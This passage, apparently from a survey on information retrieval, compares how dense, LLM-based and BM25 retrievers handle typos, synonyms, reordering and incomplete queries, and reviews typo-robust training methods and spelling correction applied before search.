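Li and colleagues suggest that LLM-based retrievers tolerate typos because their language models learned from vast amounts of untidy web text, though they add that their results don't establish this. Such pretraining isn't enough on its own, since ReasonEmbed is built on a Qwen3 language model and still loses 27%. Later training can apparently undo the benefit, possibly because models like ReasonEmbed specialise in long reasoning problems. In BRIGHT, the standard benchmark for these models, the average query length ranges from about 90 words to more than 800 depending on the subject, compared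 with six words in MS MARCO.

The models differ much less on synonyms and paraphrases than on typos. On MS MARCO, synonyms lower scores by 22% to 27% and paraphrases by 13% to 20%, and the older encoders and LLM-based retrievers differ only slightly. Typos hurt Contriever more than synonyms do, but for Qwen3, Linq and GTE, the drop from a synonym is about two to four times as large as the drop from a typo.

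This is surprising, since dense retrievers are supposed to be good at matching "car" with "automobile". But a retriever that ranks an automobile page fairly high for "car" may still rank other pages above it, and nDCG@10 falls with each place the page drops. Many of the replacement words are also poor synonyms, as the check by Penha and colleagues below shows.

### Word order and stopwords

On NQ, swapping two words lowered Contriever's performance by only about 3%. Several LLM-based retrievers lost more, and BGE-M3's loss was in between. This may be because most large language models process text only from left to right, so moving a word changes the vectors of all later tokens. BERT-type models and GTE process text in both directions, and GTE was about as stable as the older encoders. On MS MARCO and HotpotQA, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

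The random swap imitates human reordering poorly. In UQV100, a typical reordering turns "carotid cavernous fistula treatment" into "treatment carotid cavernous fistula", which keeps the name of the disease together. The program splits phrases at random, and the result can be hard even for a person to read. It can also reverse a query's meaning. For example, swapping "london" and "paris" in "flights from london to paris" would produce a request for flights in the opposite direction.

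Removing stopwords lowered performance by 3% to 10% on MS MARCO, where many queries are already close to keywords. On NQ and HotpotQA, BGE-M3 had the largest drops, about 20.5% and 16%. Questions in these datasets often begin with "who", "when" or "where", which are removed as stopwords. Without "where", the query "donkey talk bible" doesn't show that the user wants a place, which may matter to a model trained on full questions.

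GTE was the most stable model across the five changes combined, though no model was best on every change. GTE was also the most stable in the study's separate tests with planted passages.

### Why short queries suffer more

The same procedure can change a short query much more than a long one. Replacing one word alters about 17% of an average MS MARCO query, which has 6.0 words, but only about 6% of an average HotpotQA question, which has 17.6. A longer question also tends to contain several clues to the same document, so a retriever can still find it when one clue is damaged.

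Li and colleagues use this to explain why paraphrasing lowers performance by only about 3% on HotpotQA. NQ, with 9.2 words per query, falls in between in both query length and performance loss. On FiQA, with 10.8 words per query, synonyms and paraphrases still tend to lower performance more than typos do, but the results vary more between seeds and the models are harder to tell apart.

Penha and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. Across their three typo programs, BM25 lost an average of 48% of its nDCG@10 on the TREC queries, which average 5.5 words, and 30% on ANTIQUE, whose queries average 10.5. A reranker based on the language model T5 lost 36% on TREC and 24% on ANTIQUE.

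Length is only a likely explanation, because the datasets also differ in other ways. HotpotQA questions, for example, usually contain names, which paraphrases tend to keep. A paraphrase can also change most of a query, so the one-word-in-six calculation applies less directly to it than to a synonym or a typo. A cleaner test would compare short and long versions of the same questions from one dataset.

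### Changed queries that no longer mean the same

A drop rate measures robustness only if the changed query still means the same thing. "When did the apple iphone se arriving out" is clumsy but understandable. Penha and colleagues found worse cases, such as "what is blackness energy" for "what is dark energy". "Dark energy" is a physics term, and changing "dark" to "blackness" loses that meaning, so failing to find the right passage is hardly the retriever's error.

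They checked by hand every query that their paraphrasing and keyword programs had changed. On the TREC queries, only 37% of the WordNet replacements were valid, compared with 63% of the word-vector replacements, 60% of the language model's rewrites and 53% of the back-translations. The figures for ANTIQUE were similar or slightly lower. Li and colleagues use the same kinds of program but do not describe checking their output, so some of the loss they report must come from queries whose meaning changed.

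Penha and colleagues found that both paraphrasing methods sometimes returned the original query unchanged, and counted those paraphrases as invalid. An unchanged query doesn't lower a retriever's score, so if such queries remained in the 2026 test, they reduced the measured loss from paraphrasing, while broken synonyms increased the measured loss from synonyms. Part of the gap between the two losses may therefore come from the rewording programs rather than the retrievers.

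Valid synonyms can still greatly reduce retrieval scores. In the TREC test, 16 of the 43 queries had a valid WordNet synonym, and Penha and colleagues left the other 27 unchanged. BM25's average over all 43 fell from 0.480 to 0.349, so the 16 changed queries must have lost about 0.35 each on average. The T5 reranker lost about 0.42 per changed query. These results make it unlikely that bad synonyms explain all of the 22% to 27% loss in dense retrievers, although they come from only 16 queries and from systems in which BM25 finds the candidates. Nobody has measured how much of the loss bad synonyms do explain.

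### BM25 on the same kinds of change

Li and colleagues left BM25 out of these tests, partly because the poisoning attacks in the other half of their study need a model with trainable weights. The earlier study fills the gap for the two smaller datasets. The percentages below come from its nDCG@10 scores and cover all queries, including those that kept their original wording for lack of a valid change:

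| Change | TREC queries changed (of 43) | BM25's loss, TREC | BM25's loss, ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typo (average of three kinds) | 42 to 43 | 48% | 30% |
| Two words swapped | 43 | 0% | 0% |
| Stopwords removed | 37 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Synonym from word vectors | 27 | 26% | 23% |
| Synonym from WordNet | 16 | 27% | 22% |
| Translation into German and back | 23 | 17% | 29% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 26 | 2% | 4% |

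BM25 doesn't use word order, and stopwords have an IDF close to zero, so swapping words or dropping stopwords makes little or no difference to its rankings. It is therefore a good complement to a dense retriever when users type keywords or jumble their words. It offers little protection when users substitute synonyms, because relevant documents may not contain those words.

The LLM-based retrievers now look much more robust to typos than BM25, although the figures come from different datasets and the result may not hold for longer questions or other models. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* measured recall on HotpotQA and found that typos hurt sparse retrievers, the family that includes BM25, less than dense ones. Redundant text added to the query hurt sparse retrievers more than dense ones. BM25 raises a document's score for every extra query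 word it matches, even if the word is irrelevant to the request.

A changed query sometimes works better than the original. Back-translation turned "what is sosiology" into "what is sociology" and raised the nDCG@10 of a BERT reranker by 0.47. If BM25 had always received the best available version of each TREC query, its score would have risen from 0.480 to 0.540. But the best version isn't known when a search is run. When Penha and colleagues merged the results of all the changed versions by rank, BM25 scored 0.475, about the same as with the original query alone.

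### Predicting which retrievers are stable

Testing every retriever on every kind of query change takes a lot of work, so Li and colleagues looked for a property of a retriever that predicts how much its performance will drop. The best candidate was how widely its document vectors spread. They measured this by averaging the cosine similarity between the vectors of 100,000 random pairs of documents. A high average means the vectors fall within a narrow range of directions.

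The retrievers whose vectors were most similar to one another on average lost the most to small changes in wording. On MS MARCO, the correlation between average similarity and drop rate was 0.91 for misspellings, 0.92 for reordering and 0.97 for synonyms, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. On NQ it was 0.92 for misspellings and 0.85 for synonyms. On HotpotQA the correlations were weaker, at 0.75 and 0.71, and neither was clearly distinguishable from chance. The drop from paraphrasing had no consistent relationship with average similarity.

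These correlations cover only seven models, because Li and colleagues excluded Contriever, whose dot-product scores also depend on vector length. The synonym losses on MS MARCO also all lie between 22% and 27%, so the correlation of 0.97 describes differences of at most five percentage points.

To test whether crowding causes the losses, the researchers fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3 retriever (0.6 billion parameters) with a penalty for similar document vectors. On FiQA, the average similarity fell from 0.801 to 0.139, and nDCG@10 stayed at 0.355. But the model did not become consistently more robust to any of the five changes.

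A little algebra shows how this can happen. Write each document's vector as c + u, where c is a component shared by all documents and u is specific to one. If c has a squared length of 0.8 and the specific parts point in unrelated directions, two random documents have an average similarity of about 0.8. The score of a document for the query q is

q · (c + u) = q · c + q · u

The first term is the same for every document, so only the second affects the ranking. Training can shrink c, which spreads the vectors out, without changing which documents rank first for a query or its misspelled version. Crowding may be only a side effect of whatever training makes a model fragile. It is still a useful warning sign, because measuring it requires only the stored document vectors, not test queries.

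In a second experiment, which followed up on the word-order results, Li and colleagues converted the same small Qwen3 model to read in both directions, as GTE does, and trained it on MS MARCO. This brought no consistent gain either. They suggest that such a conversion may need far more training than one dataset allows. GTE's developers have not published the details of its training, so the source of its stability remains unknown.

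Within one model family, larger retrievers are more robust to changed queries. On NQ, misspellings reduced the performance of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 retriever by 17.4% and that of the 8-billion version by 10.1%. Larger versions also handled synonyms and missing stopwords better, but the gains on reordering and paraphrases were smaller and less regular. Across families, size predicts robustness poorly. For example, DIVER has about seven times as many parameters as BGE-M3 but loses more to typos on MS MARCO. Neither how evenly the vectors use their dimensions nor how strongly the network's layers can amplify a change in their input reliably predicted losses on changed queries.

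### Shoppers with different writing habits

Programs that alter queries at random don't account for individual users' writing habits. In *PersonalQuery-Benchmark*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2026) based 6,516 queries on the habits of individual Amazon customers who had reviewed musical instruments, video games or baby products. They used each customer's reviews to build a statistical profile of sentence structure, based on grammatical relations and part-of-speech sequences.

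A small language model then wrote many possible queries for each product, all with the same five key terms. For each product, the researchers chose two customers with very different profiles and gave each the query that best fitted their style. One query might list a yoghurt's features while the other begins "I am looking for". Finally, the researchers misspelled up to three words per query, using the kinds of errors each customer had made in reviews, such as "lacseto-free" for "lactose-free".

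To measure the effect of style, Liang and colleagues took the pairs in which at least one query found the product in the top ten and counted how often the other query missed it. For spelling errors, they measured how far the share of queries with the product in the top ten fell, in percentage points. The results for musical instruments were:

| System | Pairs where only one query finds the product | Fall in hit rate from spelling errors |
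|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 27.8% | 8.7 points |
| SPLADE (learned sparse) | 14.0% | 5.9 points |
| GTE-base (dense) | 19.6% | 7.7 points |
| ColBERTv2 (one vector per token) | 39.1% | 4.9 points |
| BGE-M3 Hybrid (several methods combined) | 19.9% | 4.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B (reranker) | 28.9% | 10.0 points |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B (reranker) | 20.5% | 8.9 points |

Both queries in a pair contain the same five key terms, so BM25's sensitivity to style probably comes from the words around them. In a catalogue of musical instruments, "guitar" may occur in thousands of descriptions and "looking" in very few, so BM25 gives "looking" the higher IDF and favours the few products whose descriptions contain it. ColBERTv2 adds up each query token's best match score in the document, so filler words affect its results too. SPLADE, which can give filler words very low weights, was the most stable system on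 this measure in all three product groups.

Several features of the benchmark affect how far these numbers apply elsewhere. It uses pairs of customers chosen for their strongly contrasting styles, so two typical customers would probably get more similar results. A product that moves from tenth to eleventh place counts as a miss, although a shopper might hardly notice. The queries also reflect each customer's style only modestly. When human judges saw a customer's past writing and expressed a preference between two queries, they picked the one matched to that customer 66.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

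The way Liang and colleagues filtered misspelled queries may make dense retrievers look more robust than they are compared with BM25. They discarded a misspelled query if a neural embedding model gave it a similarity below 0.9 to the correctly spelled version. This removes the errors that disturb such a model most, which would probably have disturbed GTE-base as well. It doesn't help BM25 in the same way, because an error that passes the filter can still break an exact word match.

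### Questions that break off in the middle

Users also send incomplete queries. *TeleEmbedBench* (Gajjar and Shah, 2026) tested eight embedding models, with up to 600 million parameters, on technical standards and source code for mobile networks. A language model wrote 9,000 questions, each from one passage, but cut off 1,640 of them mid-sentence. Gajjar and Shah kept these as examples of noisy input and made a second, clean set without them. A retriever scored a point if it ranked the question's source passage first.

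With passages of about 2,048 tokens, the smallest Qwen3 retriever's score fell from 0.640 on the clean set to 0.601 on the full set, and Google's EmbeddingGemma fell from 0.579 to 0.540. The weakest model, a multilingual version of the older encoder MPNet, fell from 0.271 to 0.251. These drops of 6%, 7% and 7% barely support Gajjar and Shah's conclusion that the LLM-based models are more robust to incomplete queries.

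They also understate the effect, because only 635 of the 3,000 questions are cut off at this passage length. Qwen3 averages 0.601 over the full set and 0.640 on the intact questions, so it must score about 0.46 on the cut-off ones, which is 29% lower than on the intact ones. The same calculation gives a loss of about 32% for EmbeddingGemma and 35% for the multilingual model, so the order is as Gajjar and Shah describe, but the differences are moderate.

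These estimates are rough because the cut-off questions have no complete versions to compare with and may have been longer or harder from the start. Qwen3's clean score is also uncertain. The paper's text gives 0.640 but its table gives 0.627, and using the table's score would reduce the estimated loss to about 20%.

### Changing the instruction given to the retriever

Many LLM-based retrievers read an instruction before each query, and this instruction is very easy to change. Hagen and colleagues also tested whether a better instruction could defend against changed wording, by trying different prompts with E5-Mistral on misspelled queries. None improved significantly on the instruction that the model's developers recommend.

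In Gajjar and Shah's tests, an instruction written for telecommunications raised Qwen3's accuracy on source code by 7% to 15%, depending on passage length, but lowered it by 7% to 11% on documents from 3GPP, the body that sets mobile phone standards. Averaged over all their material, the instruction made almost no difference.

Training had more effect. Hagen and colleagues tuned two models on all the query changes and made them more robust to every kind, though significant losses remained. They also warn that training on only one kind of change can make a model worse at handling the others.

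## Training retrievers on misspelled queries

Dense retrievers handle typos badly partly because their training queries contain so few. The direct remedy is to add misspelled queries to the training data and retrain. Between 2021 and 2024, several research groups did this with retrievers built on BERT or the similar-sized T5. On MS MARCO, a single typo reduced MRR@10 by 58% for a BERT retriever trained without misspelled queries, but by only 6% for the most thoroughly trained model.

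These results are the standard against which to compare defences that don't change the retriever's weights. The training methods are now mostly of historical interest, because typos harm LLM-based retrievers much less, even without special training.

### Typo augmentation

The simplest method, which Zhuang and Zuccon introduced in 2021, changes only the training data. It replaces the query in some training pairs with a misspelled version and keeps the passage, so the retriever learns directly that "ontario pc paryt" should match a page about the Ontario party. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas choose at random whether to misspell each training query, leaving about half unchanged.

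Augmentation raised the BERT retriever's MRR@10 on misspelled queries from 0.136 to 0.215. It also raised the share of relevant passages found in the top 1,000 results from 69% to 84%, so a reranker would receive more of them. MRR@10 on clean queries stayed at 0.325.

Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas added a second contrastive loss that pulls a query's vector towards that of its misspelled version and away from those of other queries. In their experiments, augmentation alone raised MRR@10 from 0.151 to 0.220, the new loss alone raised it to 0.194, and the two together raised it to 0.228.

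A model could improve in this way by learning to ignore words it doesn't recognise. To test this, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas compared the combined method with their original retriever after deleting the misspelled word from the query. The trained retriever did consistently better, so it must recover some information from the misspelled word. Names were still difficult. The trained retriever scored 22% below its score on clean queries when the typos were in random words, and 40% below when they were in phrases that the question shares with its passage.

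### Self-Teaching

Augmentation tells the retriever which passage is right for a misspelled query, but very little about how the other passages compare. The retriever's own scores for the clean query contain this information. In Self-Teaching, Zhuang and Zuccon use those scores as the target for the misspelled query. For each training query q, the procedure is:

1. A program creates a misspelled version, q′.
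2. The retriever scores both versions against the same candidate passages, one relevant and the others not.
3. A softmax turns each set of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The share of passage p for query q is s(p | q) = e^sim(q, p) / Σ e^sim(q, pᵢ), where the sum runs over all the candidates.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

loss = −ln s(p+ | q) + Σ s(p | q′) × ln( s(p | q′) / s(p | q) )

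The first term is the ordinary contrastive loss for the clean query and its relevant passage p+. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. If the clean query gives three passages shares of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the misspelled query gives them 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the divergence is about 0.20. If training moves the misspelled query's shares to 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13, the divergence falls to about 0.007.

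The KL term could also shrink if the clean query's scores became as poor as the misspelled query's. Zhuang and Zuccon prevent this by stopping the gradient on the clean side, so this term treats the clean shares as fixed and changes the model only through the misspelled query. They found this made training more stable and the results slightly better.

Self-Teaching raised the BERT retriever's MRR@10 on misspelled queries to 0.228, a small but statistically significant gain over augmentation. It needs no separate teacher model, unlike most methods that train one model on another's scores.

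### Building word vectors from letters

With both methods, BERT still receives the broken word pieces that a typo produces. CharacterBERT, a 2020 variant of BERT, replaces the WordPiece tokenizer. It gives every character a vector and uses a small convolutional network to combine these into one vector per word. The network responds to short patterns of neighbouring letters. The remaining layers work as in BERT. "Infromation" therefore enters the model as one vector instead of four, and that vector draws on many of the same letter patterns as the one for "information".

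Zhuang and Zuccon tested both encoders with and without typo training:

| Encoder | Typo training | MRR@10, clean | MRR@10, one typo | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 0.325 | 0.136 | 58% |
| BERT | augmentation | 0.325 | 0.215 | 34% |
| BERT | Self-Teaching | 0.331 | 0.228 | 31% |
| CharacterBERT | none | 0.327 | 0.159 | 51% |
| CharacterBERT | augmentation | 0.331 | 0.251 | 24% |
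| CharacterBERT | Self-Teaching | 0.325 | 0.263 | 19% |

CharacterBERT helps only a little by itself. Reading words as letters makes it possible to recognise a misspelled word, but the model has to learn to do so, and training on clean queries doesn't teach it that. None of the differences between the scores on clean queries is statistically significant. The extra network adds only about one millisecond per query at search time on a GPU.

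The experiment gives further evidence that broken word pieces, rather than the words themselves, cause much of BERT's loss. Plain BERT lost more when a typo changed more pieces, but CharacterBERT with Self-Teaching lost less. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two models differ in training as well as input.

Another way to bypass the tokenizer is to keep BERT but give it better input vectors for unfamiliar words. Sperduti and Moreo describe LOVE, a 2022 method that trains the vector for a misspelled word to be close to BERT's vector for the correct spelling.

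### Keeping different queries apart

Pulling a misspelled query towards its clean version may not be enough if another query lies nearby. Suppose the vectors of two different queries are 10 degrees apart, and a typo turns the first by 7 degrees towards the second, leaving them 3 degrees apart. If training had placed the two queries 20 degrees apart, the same typo would leave the first query closer to its clean version, at 7 degrees, than to the second query, at 13 degrees.

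Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, call this separation "contrast". Their method, Dual Self-Teaching, trains the retriever to find the right passage for a query, as usual, and also the right query for a passage. The second task pushes queries with different answers apart. A KL-divergence term for each task penalises differences between the scores for misspelled and clean queries, and each training query comes with 40 misspelled versions instead of one.

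With BERT, Dual Self-Teaching reached an MRR@10 of 0.260 on misspelled queries, compared with 0.237 for ordinary Self-Teaching in the same set-up. With CharacterBERT, the scores were 0.288 and 0.274. The two changes contributed about equally to the BERT gain. Using 40 misspellings without the second direction gave 0.249, and using the second direction with one misspelling gave 0.251.

Training with 20 misspellings worked as well on misspelled queries as training with 40, and took 23 hours instead of 31. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas's second loss already pushed different queries apart, although Tasawong and colleagues present this kind of contrast as missing from earlier methods.

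Dual Self-Teaching still uses only the clean query as the correct answer when it learns to find a query for a passage. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas changed this in *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*. They counted the clean query and all its misspelled versions as correct, and averaged the contrastive loss over them:

loss = −(1/m) Σ ln( e^sim(p, q+) / [ e^sim(p, q+) + Σ e^sim(p, q−) ] )

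Here p is the passage, m is the number of correct queries q+, and the inner sum runs over the wrong queries q−. MRR@10 rose only from 0.259 to 0.261, and recall@1000 from 0.893 to 0.902. The same change raised the MRR@10 of a simpler two-way method from 0.140 to 0.213, but that method had not used misspelled queries before. Once a retriever trains on many misspellings, the form of the loss seems to matter little. Using all the misspellings at once also takes more GPU memory.

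### Typos in pre-training

Before any retrieval training, BERT learns language by filling in blanks in text that contains few errors, such as books and Wikipedia. Zhuang, Shou and colleagues (2023), in *Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-Training for Robust Dense Retrieval*, introduced typos at this earlier stage. Their method, ToRoDer, gives BERT a further round of pre-training on the MS MARCO passages:

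1. A program selects about 30% of a passage's tokens for the usual blank-filling task and misspells about another 30%.
2. The encoder, a full 12-layer BERT, reads the damaged passage, predicts the missing words and produces one vector for the whole text.
3. A decoder with only two layers receives this vector and a copy of the passage in which the misspelled words are blank too. It has to restore all the missing words.

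The decoder is too weak to guess so many words from the rest of the text, so the encoder can reduce the loss only by putting more information into the single vector, including the correct spelling of misspelled words. The researchers then discard the decoder and train the encoder as a retriever.

An experiment with just the first round of retrieval training separates the effect of typos in pre-training from that of Self-Teaching:

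| Typos in pre-training | Self-Teaching | MRR@10, clean | MRR@10, one typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.378 | 0.198 |
| no | yes | 0.374 | 0.274 |
| yes | no | 0.377 | 0.330 |
| yes | yes | 0.377 | 0.351 |

Adding typos during pre-training helped more than Self-Teaching did, and combining the two helped most. Misspelling only 10% of the pre-training tokens raised the score on misspelled queries from 0.198 to 0.308. Going beyond 30% brought no further gain, and the score on correctly spelled queries began to fall.

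Two more rounds of training, first with harder negatives and then with a reranker's scores as the target, raised the model's score to 0.383 on misspelled queries and 0.408 on clean ones. The final model still performed well when every word in a query had a typo.

### Learning to write the correct spelling

None of these methods trains the retriever to write out a corrected query or passage in full. *Typos Correction Training Against Misspellings from Text-to-Text Transformers* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that does, called ToCoTR. It uses T5, which has an encoder for reading text and a decoder for writing it. ToCoTR first trains T5 to write out the correct text of MS MARCO passages, most of which have typos in about a fifth of their words. During this stage, markers on either side of each misspelled word show where the errors are.

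The trained network then initialises a dense retriever, which represents a query or passage with the decoder's first output vector. The retriever doesn't generate a correction at search time.

ToCoTR scored 0.313 on misspelled queries and 0.344 on clean ones. It combines a correction task with Self-Teaching, and Self-Teaching contributed more. Removing Self-Teaching lowered the score on misspelled queries to 0.273, while removing the correction task lowered it to 0.287. Teaching correction and retrieval at the same time worked worse than teaching them one after the other.

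The later methods compare as follows:

| Method | Encoder | MRR@10, clean | MRR@10, one typo | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual Self-Teaching | BERT | 0.336 | 0.260 | 23% |
| Dual Self-Teaching, multi-positive | BERT | 0.335 | 0.261 | 22% |
| Dual Self-Teaching | CharacterBERT | 0.332 | 0.288 | 13% |
| ToCoTR | T5 | 0.344 | 0.313 | 9% |
| ToRoDer | BERT | 0.408 | 0.383 | 6% |

The scores in the last two rows reflect more than typo training, because both methods also use better negatives and ToRoDer learns from a reranker. Stronger general training also helps on misspelled queries. SimLM, a BERT retriever with elaborate training that includes no typos, scored 0.236 on misspelled MS MARCO queries, slightly more than BERT with Self-Teaching.

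A typo-trained retriever can be the wrong choice if a better general one is available. Xie and colleagues tested ToCoTR on ANTIQUE, a dataset it was not trained on, and it scored an nDCG@10 of 0.286 on clean queries and 0.261 on misspelled ones. coCondenser, a strong retriever without typo training, scored 0.324 and 0.245. On those figures, ToCoTR would score higher on average only if more than about 70% of queries contained a typo.

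### Typos made by people

All these retrievers were trained on typos generated by the same kinds of program that produced the test queries, which probably inflates their scores. On Zhuang and Zuccon's 60 real misspelled queries from AOL search logs, CharacterBERT with Self-Teaching lost 33% of its nDCG@10, compared with 19% and 15% on the two TREC query sets with artificial typos. Plain BERT also lost more on the real typos (61%, against 51% and 49%), so the real queries are harder even for a model without typo training. CharacterBERT with Self-Teaching avoided about two thirds of BERT's loss on artificial typos, but slightly less than half on real ones.

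ToRoDer lost less on these queries, about 13%. It was also tested on a much larger set of real typos from a commercial web search engine, with 31,719 test queries and about six misspelled versions of each. After one round of retrieval training on the engine's data, its MRR@10 on the misspelled queries was 0.744 when the training typos were artificial and 0.775 when they came from users. With pre-training on the engine's own passages and all three rounds of retrieval training, it reached 0.779 using only artificial typos.

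Real typos are therefore useful but not essential. However, a spell-checker supplied the correct version of each query, so the data probably lacks errors that spell-checkers can't fix.

### The cost of retraining

Zhuang and Zuccon's models each took about a day to train on one GPU. ToRoDer needed eight GPUs of a more powerful type for both pre-training and retrieval training. Re-encoding the collection afterwards is manageable for MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages but takes a lot of compute for a collection of billions.

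The benefit depends on how common typos are. CharacterBERT with Self-Teaching scored much higher than plain BERT on the 60 misspelled AOL queries (0.473 against 0.283), but slightly lower on their corrected versions (0.706 against 0.722). Its average was higher once 8% of the queries contained a typo, but the advantage became statistically significant only at about 30%.

#### Retraining only the query encoder

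Changing only the query encoder avoids re-encoding the collection. Zhuang and Zuccon tried CharacterBERT for queries and ordinary BERT for passages, but this performed significantly worse than using CharacterBERT for both. They suspect that the two models produce vectors too different to align easily.

Campos, Zhai and Magnani had more success in *Noise-Robust Dense Retrieval via Contrastive Alignment Post Training*. Their method, CAPOT, freezes the document encoder of a trained BERT retriever and trains the query encoder to place an altered query close to the original and away from random queries. Ranking accuracy collapsed without a second loss term, the anchor, which penalises any movement of the clean query's vector. The anchor is needed because the stored document vectors still match that vector's old position.

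On Natural Questions, CAPOT took less than an hour on one consumer GPU, and the researchers report that it had a similar effect to augmentation. CAPOT still changes the retriever's weights, but it removes the largest source of overhead.

Tao and colleagues saw a similar collapse in 2026 when they trained the last four layers of a finished model on pairs of clean and noisy text. The model's response to noise appeared to improve, but its accuracy on actual tasks fell to almost zero. They concluded that robustness has to be built in during the original training. CAPOT's results suggest that this conclusion is too strong, at least for BERT retrievers, and that later training can work if something holds the clean vectors in place.

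### Typo training in 2026

*Multilingual Semantic Retrieval for Apple Music Search* (2026) describes a production system trained on its users' corrections. When a search fails and the user types a successful query in the same session, the two queries become a training pair, and the model learns to bring their vectors together. This raised the share of searches with the right item in the top ten by two percentage points. Some of the pairs are rewordings rather than misspellings, so better handling of typos accounts for only part of the gain.

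LLM-based retrievers have less to gain from typo training. Li and colleagues measured drops of 6% to 12%, so even perfect training would add less than 0.06 to the nDCG@10 of Qwen3, Linq or GTE on MS MARCO. ToRoDer's 6% loss of MRR@10 is at the lower end of that range, although it has roughly a seventieth as many parameters. DIVER and ReasonEmbed have more room for improvement. Self-Teaching and its successors have been tested on models the size of BERT and T5, so how much they would help a retriever with billions of parameters is unknown.

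### Problems that typo training does not address

Typo training also depends on the language. Tasawong and colleagues warn that their typo generator is designed for the English alphabet and that their method needs a large set of training queries with known answers, which many languages lack.

The methods from typo augmentation to ToCoTR were tested on misspellings but not on synonyms or paraphrases, so their results are no evidence that they handle either of those. CAPOT's training does include synonyms and paraphrases, but its clearest reported benefit is for typos.

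Ambiguous queries are a more basic problem for Self-Teaching, which uses the scores of each misspelled query's clean version as the training target. A query such as "Mercury" is already spelled correctly, so it has no clean version to provide that target.

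## Correcting spelling before the search

A search system can also correct the query first and leave the retriever as it is. On 60 real misspelled queries, Microsoft's commercial spell-checker brought a BERT retriever back to almost the score it had on correct spelling, and no typo-trained retriever in the same test came close. But two popular open-source spell-checkers wrongly changed so many correct queries that BM25 worked better without spell-checking.

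### Candidates, frequencies and context

A classic corrector works one word at a time and leaves any word in its dictionary unchanged. For other words, it looks for dictionary words within a small edit distance, which is the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one string into another. Many correctors also count swapping two neighbouring letters as one change.

The query "ontario pc paryt" contains the typo "paryt". A single edit can delete a letter from it in 5 ways, swap neighbouring letters in 4, replace a letter in 125 or insert one in 156. Only two of the resulting strings are common English words. Deleting the "y" gives "part", and swapping the last two letters gives "party".

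To choose among candidate corrections, the open-source tool pyspellchecker takes the one that is most frequent in a word list, as Zelch, Lahmann and Hagen (2024) explain in *Embedding-based Query Spelling Correction*. If "part" occurs 500 times per million words and "party" 250 times, the tool produces "ontario pc part" instead of the correct "ontario pc party".

A better corrector also asks how likely each slip is. It picks the word w with the highest value of

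P(w) × P(typed string | w)

where P(w) is how common the word is, and the second factor is the chance that someone who meant w would type this string. If people swap those two letters once in 500 times and add a stray "y" once in 2,000, "party" scores 250/500 = 0.5 and "part" scores 500/2,000 = 0.25. Context widens the gap. If "party" is 100 times as likely as "part" after "ontario pc", the corrector can use those odds in place of the plain frequencies, and "party" wins by 400 to 1.

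In the imaginary collection from the BM25 example, correcting "ontario paryt" to "ontario party" raises the best document's score from 3.89 back to 6.19. Correcting it to "ontario part" leaves that score at 3.89 and raises the score of every page that contains "part".

A dictionary check misses typos that are themselves words, such as "their" for "there", because only context can reveal them. It also wrongly flags many names and technical terms that general dictionaries omit.

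### Correction by a language model

A language model can correct a query's spelling from an instruction alone. Zelch and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to act as a spelling corrector for search queries and respond with exactly the corrected query. The model generates each token of the new query based on the entire original query, so it uses context without a separate step. It doesn't use a candidate list, and it can repair missing spaces as easily as swapped letters.

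GPT-3.5 corrected the query "how can i keep my rabit indoors", while pyspellchecker and Hunspell, the spell-checker in OpenOffice and Mozilla's software, changed "rabit" to "habit" or "barit". GPT-3.5 was also the only one of the four correctors tested that fixed misspelled names, such as changing "natalie holloway" to "natalee holloway".

The same freedom lets the model make unrequested changes. GPT-3.5 often added question marks and corrected the grammar, and its output occasionally included stray text such as "corrected search query".

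### Spell-checkers against typo-trained retrievers

Zhuang and Zuccon collected 60 real misspelled queries into a dataset called DL-typo, with 15 queries each for inserted, deleted, swapped and substituted letters. The queries come from a public corpus that includes corrections by human annotators. They ran the misspelled and corrected versions of each query through seven retrievers and judged the relevance of every passage that appeared in a top ten, about 64 per query.

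They compared their best typo-trained retriever, CharacterBERT with Self-Teaching, with a plain BERT retriever behind a spell-checker. One of the spell-checkers was pyspellchecker. The other was Microsoft's Bing service, which draws on crawled text and records of how people use the search engine:

| System | MS MARCO MRR@10, clean | MS MARCO MRR@10, one typo | DL-typo nDCG@10, corrected by people | DL-typo nDCG@10, misspelled |
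|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 0.325 | 0.136 | 0.722 | 0.283 |
| pyspellchecker, then plain BERT | 0.276 | 0.231 | 0.700 | 0.475 |
| CharacterBERT with Self-Teaching | 0.325 | 0.263 | 0.706 | 0.473 |
| Bing, then plain BERT | 0.324 | 0.303 | 0.719 | 0.716 |

Bing's spelling correction recovered about 99% of the performance that plain BERT lost to real typos, and 88% of what it lost to artificial ones. Unlike the typo-trained retriever, Bing's service did better on real typos than on artificial ones, probably because it learned from real users. Some artificial typos also produce another valid word, which is hard for any corrector to detect.

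Sixty queries are too few to detect small differences, but the gap between 0.716 and 0.473 is far too large to be due to chance. The other three typo-trained retrievers scored between 0.408 and 0.443. Zhuang and Zuccon did not test Bing in front of a typo-trained retriever, so it is unclear whether combining the two defences would work better than either alone. Any further gain on DL-typo would be small, because real typos lower scores so little after correction.

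On real typos, pyspellchecker matched the trained retriever, but it lowered the score on clean MS MARCO queries by 15% because it changed words that were already correct.

### When no correction works better

Zelch and colleagues measured that side effect. They ran four correctors before BM25 on queries as users had written them, using the 200 ANTIQUE test queries and the TREC Deep Learning queries of 2019 and 2020. About a quarter of the ANTIQUE queries contained an error, often just a missing apostrophe. One TREC set had three errors in total and the other had four.

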